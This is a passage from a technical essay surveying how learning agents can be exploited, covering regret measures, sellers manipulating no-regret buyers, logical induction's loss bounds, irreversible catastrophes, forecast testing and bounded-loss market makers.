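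This shows that some pair of agents can cooperate, but not that any given pair will. The two agents in the proof coordinate their random tests, and nothing suggests that agents running separate auctions would do the same. The agents also choose which rounds count as tests. Each sometimes gets 1 by defecting while the other is testing a hypothesis that recommends cooperation, but the proof doesn't count those rounds as tests of the hypotheses that recommend defecting, which the criterion allows.

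### The case against requiring low regret

No-regret learning also judges an agent against a list of rivals, but it counts the rewards the agent would have received from options it passed up. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is a mistake when the environment predicts the agent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets a buyer take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. On average, the box the buyer takes therefore contains 75 cents, and he loses 25 cents.

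A buyer who follows causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice brings about, will still take a box. He reasons that the boxes are already full or empty and that at most one is empty, so at least one has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, which is well worth a dollar. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, the buyer will pay, although he could refuse both offers for free.

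Oesterheld and colleagues use a simpler version. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would know which one it was going to choose and would therefore prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A bounded inductive agent avoids this problem by learning to take A almost every time. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always right, while B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

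This agent earns 1/2 a round, but its external regret is also 1/2 a round, because choosing B would have earned 1 every time. An agent that alternates between A and B has a regret of 1/4 a round, the lowest any deterministic agent can achieve, but it earns only 1/4 a round.

An agent that can randomise in a way nobody can predict can achieve low regret, but low regret may still be a bad goal. In another example, the agent chooses between two options and takes the first with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. Always taking the first earns 3/4 a round, with a regret of 1/4. Always taking the second earns 1/4 a round, with no regret. A no-regret learner must therefore learn to take the second option, and so earn a third of what it would by always taking the first.

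Defenders of causal decision theory would accept that result, since the second option pays more once p is fixed. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have debated for decades. Bounded inductive agents agree with evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what others have predicted. But that dispute does not affect one variant. If both options pay 1/4 + p/2, every agent has zero regret, whether it earns 3/4 or 1/4.

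Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but say they are bothered mainly by a theory of rationality that depends on it. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives the more practical reason that predicting other players and responding to them is the core of game theory. Randomising may not help even when it is possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin.

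### Short sight and a single reward

A bounded inductive agent is myopic, meaning that it learns to get the highest reward in the current round, whatever the effect on later rounds. This limits its protection against money extraction. If a trader offers a good reward now in exchange for worse options tomorrow, the agent will accept, and the theorem then guarantees only the best sure payment among those worse options.

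An auction might be able to account for rewards further in the future. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an auction in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program could bid 0.3 for control, spend a round on preparations that earn nothing, and then sell control for 0.5 to a program that can use them. At equilibrium, each program has a reason to bid the long-run value of the situation. But the paper is a short set of proposals and does not prove that such a market meets anything like the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues.

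Myopia also costs the agent money when it would benefit from a commitment. Suppose it sees a coin toss each day and then chooses between $5 and $10. On heads it gets another $100 if a reliable predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 on tails. Taking the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads would earn an average of $57.50 a day, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But if a hypothesis recommends the $10 on tails and estimates a reward of $10, its estimate is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent ends up taking the $10.

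The guarantees hold only in the limit, as in logical induction, and they concern rewards rather than beliefs. The agent's estimates for related options need not be consistent, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could make them so. They also assume that reward is a single number, so the theory doesn't cover an agent with several separate rewards and no fixed way to trade them off.

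### Choosing without complete worlds

The reward does not have to come from a utility function over complete descriptions of the world, and the agent never needs to imagine a world in full detail. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that rational choice in general does not need such a function. He rejects a common picture in which each possible world is a complete physical state of the universe and a computable function gives each world a value.

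His main example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if the agent never does. A program that calculates this value from a complete history would search for the day the agent pressed the button. If the agent never did, the program would search forever and never return −10. The utility function is therefore not computable, even though the preference is easy to state.

Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who assign values directly to events, such as "I press the button this week". The value of an event must equal the probability-weighted average value of the more specific events it divides into, but there need not be any completely specific events. In the example, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. At 90% its prospects are worth 8, and at 60% they are worth 2. Demski would go further and let the agent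 revise these expectations however it likes, as long as they are not too easy to exploit, as in logical induction.

This does not always lead to good choices. If delay has benefits, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing it will eventually press it. No trader could profit by betting against that belief, because no finite amount of evidence can disprove it. One reviewer of the essay also doubted that expectations are easier to compute than utilities. If someone picks a random program at the start and the button gets pressed when the program halts, anyone can check whether it has halted by a given day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that it ever will.

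Bounded inductive agents could not learn this preference either, because they learn from rewards that arrive after each choice, and the −10 would never arrive.

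## Can a strategic opponent still profit from a learner?

Regret measures how much less a learner earned than some alternative would have earned against the same sequence of payoffs. In repeated trade, the other party helps to produce that sequence. If it knows how the learner works, it can choose each move for its effect on the learner's later behaviour. A learner can therefore finish with no regret and still lose most of its potential gains to the other party.

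### A seller who starts by giving the goods away

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer, much as a search engine sells advertising slots. The item's value to the buyer varies from round to round. The buyer chooses its bids with a no-regret algorithm and learns the price only after bidding. This model is plausible, since earlier research found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

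The seller's scheme works on learners that Braverman and colleagues call mean-based. Such a learner tracks the total each action would have earned so far. If one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner takes the lower-scoring action with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge and many other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

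Suppose the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and $1 in the remaining quarter. At a fixed price of 25 cents the item always sells, at 50 cents it sells half the time, and at $1 it sells a quarter of the time. All three prices bring in an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed price does better.

The seller instead allows only two bids. A bid of zero wins nothing, and a bid of $1 wins the item at whatever price the seller has set. That price is zero for the first 600 rounds and $1 for the last 600. The buyer learns separately for each value:

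- When the item is worth $1, bidding never loses money, so the buyer bids in every such round.
- When it is worth 50 cents, bidding gains 50 cents a round in the first half and loses 50 cents a round in the second. The total for bidding doesn't fall back to zero until round 1,200, so the buyer bids to the end.
- When it is worth 25 cents, bidding gains 25 cents a round and then loses 75 cents. The total reaches zero at round 800, and the buyer stops.

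In rounds 601 to 800 the seller collects $1 every time. In the last 400 rounds it collects $1 half the time, which brings its revenue to $400. The buyer has no regret at any value. When the item is worth 50 cents, for example, the buyer makes nothing overall, the same as if it had never bid.

The seller can earn more by offering more bids, each a bargain at first and overpriced later. Braverman and colleagues prove that with the right timing the seller can collect nearly the full value of the item in every round, which here comes to almost $600. The seller fixes the whole schedule in advance, and the same schedule works whatever the buyer's values are.

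This scheme relies on tempting the buyer to bid more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids loses less, but a seller can still exploit it with a simple auction whose minimum price falls over time. Suppose winners pay what they bid, a bid of 50 cents always wins, and a bid of 25 cents wins only after round 400. When the item is worth $1, bidding 50 cents gains 50 cents a round from the start, while bidding 25 cents gains 75 cents a round but only from round 401. The total gain from bidding 25 cents doesn't catch up until round 1,200, so the buyer spends 800 rounds paying twice what it needs to. The seller collects $350.

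The buyer looks foolish only to someone who knows the schedule. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer that suddenly faces high prices cannot tell whether they will last. The buyer could add a rule to its list of alternatives, such as bidding only when the last price was below its value for today's item. That would defeat this seller, but a seller who knew the rule could look for a schedule that defeats it too.

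### What an opponent can get by committing

Game theorists measure an opponent's gain from such schemes against the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and sticking to it while the other player gives its best response. In the sales example this is the revenue from the best fixed price, 25 cents a round.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can always get about its Stackelberg payoff per round from a no-regret learner. The opponent only has to play its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner will learn the best response.

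They also give a game in which an opponent gets much more from a mean-based learner. Each cell of the table lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the opponent a payoff of −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, its payoff is at most 0 whether the learner chooses Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

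Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always take the action with the highest total, which a mean-based learner comes close to doing in a long game. After 500 rounds, the totals for Left, Mid and Right are 5, −500 and 0. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now by far the best action, but its total starts from −500 and doesn't reach Right's until the end. The opponent earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, or an average of nearly 1 a round over the whole game.

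The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is 0. Its swap regret is 495, because it would have earned that much by playing Mid in the rounds when it played Right.

### Why low swap regret holds the opponent to that value

Swap regret compares each action with the alternatives using only the rounds in which the learner took that action. Hartline explains how this protects the learner in the game above. When the learner moves to Right, it starts a new record for Right. Mid is ahead by 1 a round from the start of this record, because Mid's 500 bad rounds belong to the record for Left. The learner soon switches to Mid, so the opponent's plan fails.

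Deng and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every game of this kind. The argument sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner played b, and let $\alpha^b$ be the mixture of actions the opponent used in those rounds. If the learner has no swap regret, b was a best response to $\alpha^b$, or nearly so. The opponent could therefore have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received b in reply, which by definition earns it no more than the Stackelberg value V. In Hartline's version, if the learner's swap regret is r per round, then

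$$\text{opponent's average payoff} = \sum_b \beta_b \, u_O(\alpha^b, b) \;\le\; V + C r$$

where $u_O$ is the opponent's payoff and C is a constant that depends on the game. As r goes to zero, the opponent's advantage disappears.

Low external regret is enough in two special cases. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. If the game is zero-sum, whatever the opponent wins the learner loses, so the learner's regret caps the opponent's winnings.

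A learner is non-manipulable if no opponent, whatever its payoffs, gains in the long run by varying its strategy instead of fixing one. A no-regret learner facing a single opponent has this property exactly when it has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues value the property partly for its simplicity. The opponent has no reason to vary its strategy, and the learner doesn't need to know what the opponent wants.

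### Small profits in zero-sum games

Even in zero-sum games, the cap applies only to the average. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's past penalties and leans towards the side where diving would have worked best. The kicker can exploit this by alternating sides. After she kicks left, the goalkeeper is slightly more likely to dive left, so she kicks right. She has then kicked equally often to each side, and she repeats the pattern.

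If the goalkeeper uses Hedge with learning rate η and always saves the shot when he guesses the side, the kicker scores with probability about 1/2 + η/4 on every second kick. With the best learning rate for 10,000 kicks, she scores about 29 more goals than the 5,000 she would expect against a goalkeeper who picks sides at random. Over a million kicks, with the learning rate adjusted to match, she scores about 294 more. Her gain grows with the square root of the number of kicks, so her gain per kick goes to zero.

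Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that noise often doesn't protect the goalkeeper, even if he works from inaccurate reports and his opponent cannot see the errors in them. Under fairly general conditions, an opponent who knows the learning rule and can estimate the learner's average response still gains on the order of the square root of T.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the definition. It doesn't under the standard of no-regret learning, because the kicker's average gain goes to zero. The logical induction criterion uses total profit, and the kicker's expected total grows without limit. A trader that could make unlimited total profit with a bounded risk of loss would be exploiting the market.

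### Where the protection runs out

The constant C can be very large. In an example from Hartline, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it answers Up with Right, and both earn nothing otherwise. A best-responder always answers Up with Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the learner loses only 0.01 by answering Up with Left, so each unit of regret can give the opponent 100 units. A learner with a regret of 0.001 a round might be playing Left a tenth of the time, which would give the opponent 0.1 a round. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the general bound for Hedge with two actions guarantees a regret this low only after about 350,000 rounds.

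Private information also weakens the guarantee. The buyer in the first auction had no swap regret if one counts it separately for each value. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer bid in every round, and replacing all those bids with zero would not have helped. But when the item was worth 25 cents, it stopped bidding at round 800. Doing the same at 50 cents would have saved it about $50, since the item was worth 50 cents in about 100 of the later rounds.

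Braverman and colleagues build a learner with no regret of this kind and prove that the seller can earn no more from it than by charging the best fixed price. The learner would have gained nothing by acting as if its value were lower, just as a buyer in a well-designed auction gains nothing by understating what the item is worth to it. Later work extends the idea to other games with private information and to games with several moves in sequence. Collina and colleagues cite a 2025 result that gives the exact condition for non-manipulability in a broad class of such games, along with efficient algorithms that meet it.

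Learners that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Collina and colleagues prove this with a game in which two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 for matching the opponent's choice, while the opponent earns 1 when the learners differ from each other. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same history, so they always assign the same probabilities to the two choices, but they draw their actions independently. They differ most often when those probabilities are 50–50, and then they differ half the time.

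If the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the learners stay very close to 50–50. If it tosses a fair coin every round, one number will by chance come up more often, and both learners will lean towards it. At 60–40 they differ only 48% of the time, instead of 50%. Other fixed strategies have the same problem, so the opponent does better by varying its play. Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 0.000006 a round, but their inequalities are loose and the true gap may be much larger. The learners lose almost nothing, since they match the opponent about half the time in either case.

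Collina and colleagues also give algorithms that prevent joint manipulation in any finite game. In each round, all the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game built from the history so far, and each plays its own part of that equilibrium. They don't need shared random numbers because they all see the opponent's past moves.

The drawback is the amount of computation, which is unavoidable in general. To prove this, Collina and colleagues take an arbitrary two-player game between learners and add an opponent that can profit from either learner's mistakes. For every action a learner could switch to, the opponent has a move that earns it exactly what the learner would gain by switching. The opponent makes no profit only if neither learner would gain by switching, which means the two are at a Nash equilibrium. Any efficient way to keep this opponent from profiting would therefore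 also solve the intractable problem of finding approximate Nash equilibria.

If the learners could share private random numbers, they would in effect be a single learner, and the problem would go away. In the matching game, their choices would never differ. Sharing might suit copies of one program that work for the same owner, but competing sellers on a marketplace may not trust one another enough to do this, and the law often restricts what they can share.

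### Does it help that the opponent's computing power is limited?

Logical induction protects an agent by limiting how fast its adversaries can compute. A similar limit might protect a mean-based learner if good manipulation were hard to plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that it is hard in one sense. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time opponent can always earn within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best possible sequence of moves would earn, even if it knows the learner's rule exactly and can randomise. The proof turns a hard network problem, finding a large set of points with no two connected, into a game in which the opponent earns more by finding a larger set.

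This result gives the learner little protection, because it concerns only the optimal manipulation in worst-case games. An opponent may settle for a good manipulation in an ordinary game. The seller who gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1, for example, needs very little computation. Unlike a logical inductor, a mean-based learner has no guarantee that covers every efficient opponent.

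### Counting the opponent's reactions

In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a measure that takes the opponent's reactions into account. Policy regret asks what the learner would have earned if it had played some fixed action from the start and the opponent had reacted to that instead. If the payoff in round t may depend on all the learner's actions so far, then

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, a, \ldots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_t)$$

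In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection and 1 for defecting alone. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's last move. A learner that always defects earns 25.75 over 100 rounds. It has no external or swap regret, because cooperating in any round would have earned it less against the opponent's actual moves. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 75. The difference, 49.25, is its policy regret.

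No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. An opponent might choose one of two opening moves in advance and give zero reward for the rest of the game to a learner that plays that move, and the learner can't know which one to avoid. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that low policy regret is achievable if the opponent's reactions depend only on the learner's last few moves. The learner can then repeat each action for a long block of rounds, so that reactions to earlier actions die out and it can see what the current action is worth. It learns more slowly this way, with total regret of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

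Low policy regret doesn't make up for high swap regret. The seller in the first auction fixed all its prices in advance, so the buyer's policy regret equaled its external regret, which was zero. Policy regret shows when a learner missed a chance to cooperate, but not that the seller designed its price schedule for this kind of buyer.

### What an agent should be safe from

An AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates for someone will often face a party that knows more and plans further ahead, such as the operator of the marketplace it trades on. If "unexploitable" means only that the agent doesn't end up poorer by trading, low external regret is enough, provided that refusing to trade is an option. The agent's long-run average earnings are then at least what it would get by refusing every offer. This standard rules out money pumps, but it still allows the seller to take nearly all of the buyer's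 gains.

Resisting bounded adversaries seems too weak a standard for an agent that is supposed to gain from trading. A better standard is that the other party should gain nothing by scheming. Low swap regret, together with the stronger conditions needed when there is private information, achieves this. It caps the other party's winnings at the Stackelberg value but guarantees the agent very little.

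In the sales example, the seller earns $300 at a fixed price of 25 cents, 50 cents or $1, while the buyer keeps $300, $150 or nothing, respectively. The buyer who fell for the free items kept $150, from the free rounds in which the item was worth $1 to it. That is more than a buyer immune to manipulation would keep at a fixed price of $1. Braverman and colleagues leave open how often an exploitable way of learning makes both sides better off.

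Still, this is not a good reason to prefer full coherence. The Stackelberg value is by definition what a committed player gets from someone who responds perfectly, so a coherent agent that treats each round separately would concede just as much. An agent that plans across rounds might do better by turning down a high price today to get a lower one tomorrow. But it would need some idea of how the seller will react, and the plan can fail if the seller really has committed to its price. If the worry is manipulation, it is therefore reasonable to call an agent "safe" when its opponent can get no more than the Stackelberg value. This kind of safety doesn't help with unequal bargaining power, and a person who sends an agent to deal with a monopolist should expect to pay the monopoly price.

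## How much can be lost before the guarantee applies?

The cap on a scheming opponent's winnings takes effect only as the learner's regret goes to zero, and the other guarantees so far also concern the long run. Someone who has to use the agent next month will want to know how much it could lose by then. Some of these theories give a bound on that loss, although it may be large, but logical induction gives almost no such bound.

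### One large win

Suppose a logical inductor prices a share of some theorem at one ten-thousandth of a cent. A trader buys a million shares for $1, the theorem is proved, and the trader stops trading with shares worth $1 million. Its plausible net worth has never been below −$1 or above $999,999, so its gains are bounded and it has not exploited the market. Winning a billion dollars, or a million on each of a thousand days, would not count as exploitation either, because the criterion forbids only an endless series of such wins.

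The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does somewhat better than their criterion requires. The trading firm that combines all the efficient traders never gains as much as $1, and its members can lose at most $2 between them. So if trader number k has a budget of b dollars and a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup> in the firm, it can never gain more than

$$3 \times 2^{k+b}$$

dollars from the day it enters. For trader 3 with a budget of $1, the cap is $48. For trader 17 it is $786,432, and trader 18 is the first that could win the million. The designer chooses the order of the list, so anyone who fears a particular strategy can put it first and hold it to $12. But the list has to contain every efficient trader, and the cap doubles with each place, so for nearly all of them it is too high to matter.

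### Why nobody can compute the waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the time a logical inductor takes to recognise a theorem is unpredictable for every inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs.

The proof assumes that some program can predict this time and derives something impossible. Given a sentence and a margin, say 1%, the program would name a day after which the price stays above 99 cents if the sentence is a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

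1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. For every margin, look for a day later than the one the program named on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search finds its proof, and the second finds nothing because the program's predictions are right. If it is not a theorem, the first search finds nothing. The price of an unprovable sentence settles strictly below $1, so for a small enough margin it will be too low on some late day, and the second search will find that day. One of the searches therefore always ends with the correct answer. Since no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem, the program cannot exist.

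The proof concerns waiting times calculated from the sentence alone. It doesn't exclude a bound that also uses the length of the sentence's shortest proof, but such a bound wouldn't help someone who uses the inductor because they don't know whether the sentence has a proof.

Regret learning, by contrast, lets an agent calculate the worst case before the first round. Hedge's total regret over T rounds with N actions is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. With 10 actions, that is an average of about 11% a round over 100 rounds, and guaranteeing at most 1% a round takes about 11,500 rounds.

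These figures assume payoffs between 0 and 1. If the best and worst payoffs in a round can differ by $1,000, the bound of 107 for 10,000 rounds becomes $107,000. If they can differ by $1 million, the bound for 100 rounds is about $10.7 million. If a single round can cost any amount, there is no bound.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Even a correct bound on regret may miss what matters, because it adds up gains and losses as if one could make up for the other. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that a learner with vanishing average regret may still make any number of mistakes, each of them as costly as you like. For errors that nothing can repair, such as a fatal crash, they replace the sum of payoffs with a product. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The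 chance of getting through all T rounds is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If its score is the sum of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, it loses 5 points out of a possible 10,000, or 0.05% a round. But its chance of surviving all 100 mistakes is only about 0.6%. If it makes 1,000 such mistakes in a million rounds, its average loss falls to 0.005% a round, but its chance of survival is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for the total chance of catastrophe to be small, because a standard regret bound limits only the average loss.

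Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reports that analyses of agents whose actions change their situation usually assume either that something periodically resets the agent or that it can get from any situation to any other. Without such an assumption, an agent can face what the paper calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, an agent that faces this choice once can do no better than guess in the worst case, so over 10,000 rounds it should expect to earn at least 5,000 less than the better action would have given it.

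Other analyses allow for permanent damage but compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell counts as a success, since all its actions there are equally bad. External and swap regret have the same defect, because they take the payoffs available in each round as given. If a trader bankrupts the agent in the first round, the agent has no regret in any later round.

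Bounded inductive agents are in an even worse position, because their criterion requires them to keep experimenting. Suppose a hypothesis recommends something disastrous in every round and promises a reward of 1. The agent may reject it forever only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so a single test can lower the record by at most 1. Even after a disaster, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis forever, though more and more rarely, so the theory makes sense for an agent that can survive these tests.

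An agent can also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that, in each round, can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If it acts only when the situation looks familiar, and all situations come from one fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. No method can achieve this if every situation is far from anything the agent knows. Always abstaining could then mean giving up a reward of 1 in every round, and the agent has no safe way to find out whether it is. The bounds also worsen exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so they are useful only when there are few. The other main remedy is to let the agent ask an overseer for help.

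A trading agent can abstain by refusing unfamiliar offers, which limits how much a trader can take from it early on. But it also misses good offers until it has another way to recognise them.

A coherent agent begins with probabilities, so it can weigh the harm of an experiment before trying it and doesn't have to test every option. A regret learner lacks this protection unless someone who already knows which actions are dangerous leaves them off its list. But coherence doesn't make the agent's probabilities correct. If a coherent agent is 90% sure that the wrong door leads to Heaven, it will open that door and lose everything without ever accepting a Dutch book.

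### Opponents with more computing power, or a secret

An agent may also meet an adversary that its guarantee doesn't cover, such as a trader with a computer fast enough to find the digits of pi it is betting on. An opponent with secret information can do as much damage without extra computing power. Suppose the opponent multiplies two large primes and offers bets on the last digit of the smaller one. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and an agent that cannot factor the product will reasonably price a $1 ticket on each at 25 cents. The opponent buys the right ticket and makes 75 cents on every new number. The guarantee in logical induction covers efficient traders, which are programs that work from the date and the history of prices, and no such program contains the factors of numbers that the opponent has yet to choose.

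Research on testing forecasters shows in more detail how much depends on which side has more computing power. A test, such as a calibration test, looks at a finite record of forecasts and outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster. It should nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that, for every such test, someone who knows nothing about what is being forecast can pass with high probability by suitably randomising their forecasts, whatever the outcomes are. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, asked what happens if the forecaster has limited computing time.

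Their first result is that a tester with somewhat more time than the forecaster can defeat it. The tester runs the forecaster's program in advance and writes down a sequence of wet and dry days, choosing for each day an outcome to which the program gives a probability of 1/2 or less. After 20 days, the program has given the sequence a probability below one in a million. The test fails a forecaster only if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below, say, 5%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities therefore has less than a 5% chance of failing. By targeting each program in turn, the tester can construct a single endless sequence that eventually defeats every forecaster that runs within a given time limit.

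Their second test is quick to run. A long record of rainy and dry days, read as ones and zeros, may spell out a whole number followed by its prime factors. The tester checks whether the factors are prime and multiply to the right number, which is easy. If they do, the tester looks up the probability the forecaster gave to those factors once the number was known, and fails the forecaster if it was below 5%. To pass whatever the weather did, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the right factors at least a 5% chance for every number. One could then factor any number by drawing repeatedly from its forecasts, about 20 times on average. Much of modern cryptography depends on the belief that nobody can factor large numbers quickly. An ignorant forecaster could pass a third test, also fast, only if it could solve problems that are probably harder still.

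The test is powerful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A trader doesn't have that advantage, because it has to bet before the factors appear. A forecaster can therefore fail the factoring test without being open to losses to traders of its own speed, though it would lose to someone who knew the factors in advance.

Fortnow and Vohra put no computational limit on the weather, so it may produce the factors of any number. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, then for every polynomial-time test that reliably passes informed forecasters, some polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing can also pass with high probability.

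This is consistent with the first result of Fortnow and Vohra because the forecaster and the test are chosen in a different order. For any forecaster with a fixed time limit, there is a test with a longer limit that defeats it, and for any such test, there is a forecaster with a still longer limit that passes. Logical inductors and bounded inductive agents also get their guarantees by running more slowly than the adversaries they guard against. This works in theory because the designer chooses the adversaries first, but an agent in a real marketplace has a fixed computer, and anyone can rent a bigger one.

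### How much, instead of whether

Since every agent can be exploited by someone, it is useful to measure how badly. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed a measure for incoherent probabilities, the rate of guaranteed loss. It is the sure loss divided by the amount at stake, which corrects for the fact that a bookie can increase the loss just by raising the stakes.

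The agent that gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each, and is sure to lose 20 cents overall. Counting each ticket separately, the most it could lose is $1.20, so its rate of loss is 20 cents in $1.20, or a sixth. An agent that gives 50.5% to each has a rate of about 1%. If the first agent's owner lets it risk no more than $600 at a time, no bookie can be certain of taking more than $100. Dividing instead by the most the bookie could lose, 80 cents, gives the first agent a rate of a quarter.

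The rate is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, so computing it for a long list of logically connected sentences is at least as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete. The rate also counts only sure losses, so the agent that is certain a fair coin is biased has a rate of zero even though it loses 40 cents a toss on average.

In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced a similar measure for preferences, the money pump index, which uses a record of what a person bought and at what prices. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for $9. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for $9. Each week she could have had the other basket for $6, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who could store the food would buy each basket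 in the week it costs $6 and sell it to her in the week she pays $9. His profit would be $6 of the $18 she spends, so the index is a third.

A long record can contain an enormous number of such overlapping cycles, and Echenique and colleagues summarised them by the mean or median index. Bart Smeulders and colleagues showed in 2013 that computing either is NP-hard, but that the highest and lowest values are easy to compute. The highest is more useful for judging an agent's safety, because it belongs to the cycle an exploiter would most want to find. Like the rate of guaranteed loss, it doesn't measure how often the agent will meet an exploiter.

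A designer can also limit the loss directly. The economist Robin Hanson devised a market maker, based on the logarithmic scoring rule, that always quotes a price and can lose only a fixed sum. Let $q_i$ be the number of $1 tickets it has sold on outcome i, and let b be a number chosen in advance. Traders pay whatever they add to the total

$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i / b}$$

C(q) starts at b ln n, so when trading ends the market maker has collected C(q) − b ln n. If outcome i happens, it pays out $q_i$ dollars, which is never more than C(q). Its loss is therefore at most b ln n, or $69.31 with b = 100 and two outcomes.

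Suppose a trader who knows it will rain buys tickets until the price rises from 50 to 90 cents. The trader buys about 220 tickets for $160.94. When it rains, the trader collects $219.72 and the market maker loses $58.78. If the trader keeps buying until the price reaches 99 cents, the loss rises to $68.31. The cap on the market maker's loss holds from the first trade, regardless of the trader's computing power or private information. The guarantees for logical inductors have none of these properties.

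The cap applies to each market separately, so an agent that runs 1,000 of them could lose $69,310. It could halve b with each new question, which would keep the total under $138.63 for any number of questions. But a small b makes the price easy to move. With b = 1, anyone can push the price of rain from 50 to 90 cents for $1.61, and an agent that makes other decisions based on that price may lose much more than the cap.

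## Incomplete preferences: can gaps be kept without being exploited?

Hanson's market maker can cap its loss because it measures every gain and loss in dollars. An agent with incomplete preferences has no common measure like this, and a trader can try to use the gaps to leave it worse off. Several economists and philosophers think the agent can protect itself and still keep the gaps.

### The pump and the two bets

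Suppose an agent holds A, a place at a music school with a $100 grant. It prefers A to A−, the same place without the grant, but it cannot rank B, a place at medical school, against either of them. A trader offers it B for A, and later A− for B. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with its original place but without the $100.

The agent can keep A or turn down the later offer, but its preferences also allow it to accept both trades. If it decides each trade by tossing a coin, the trader's first attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, and the trader can always try again.

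In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga gave a similar example for beliefs. A bookie offers an agent two bets, one right after the other, on a coin that may be biased. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

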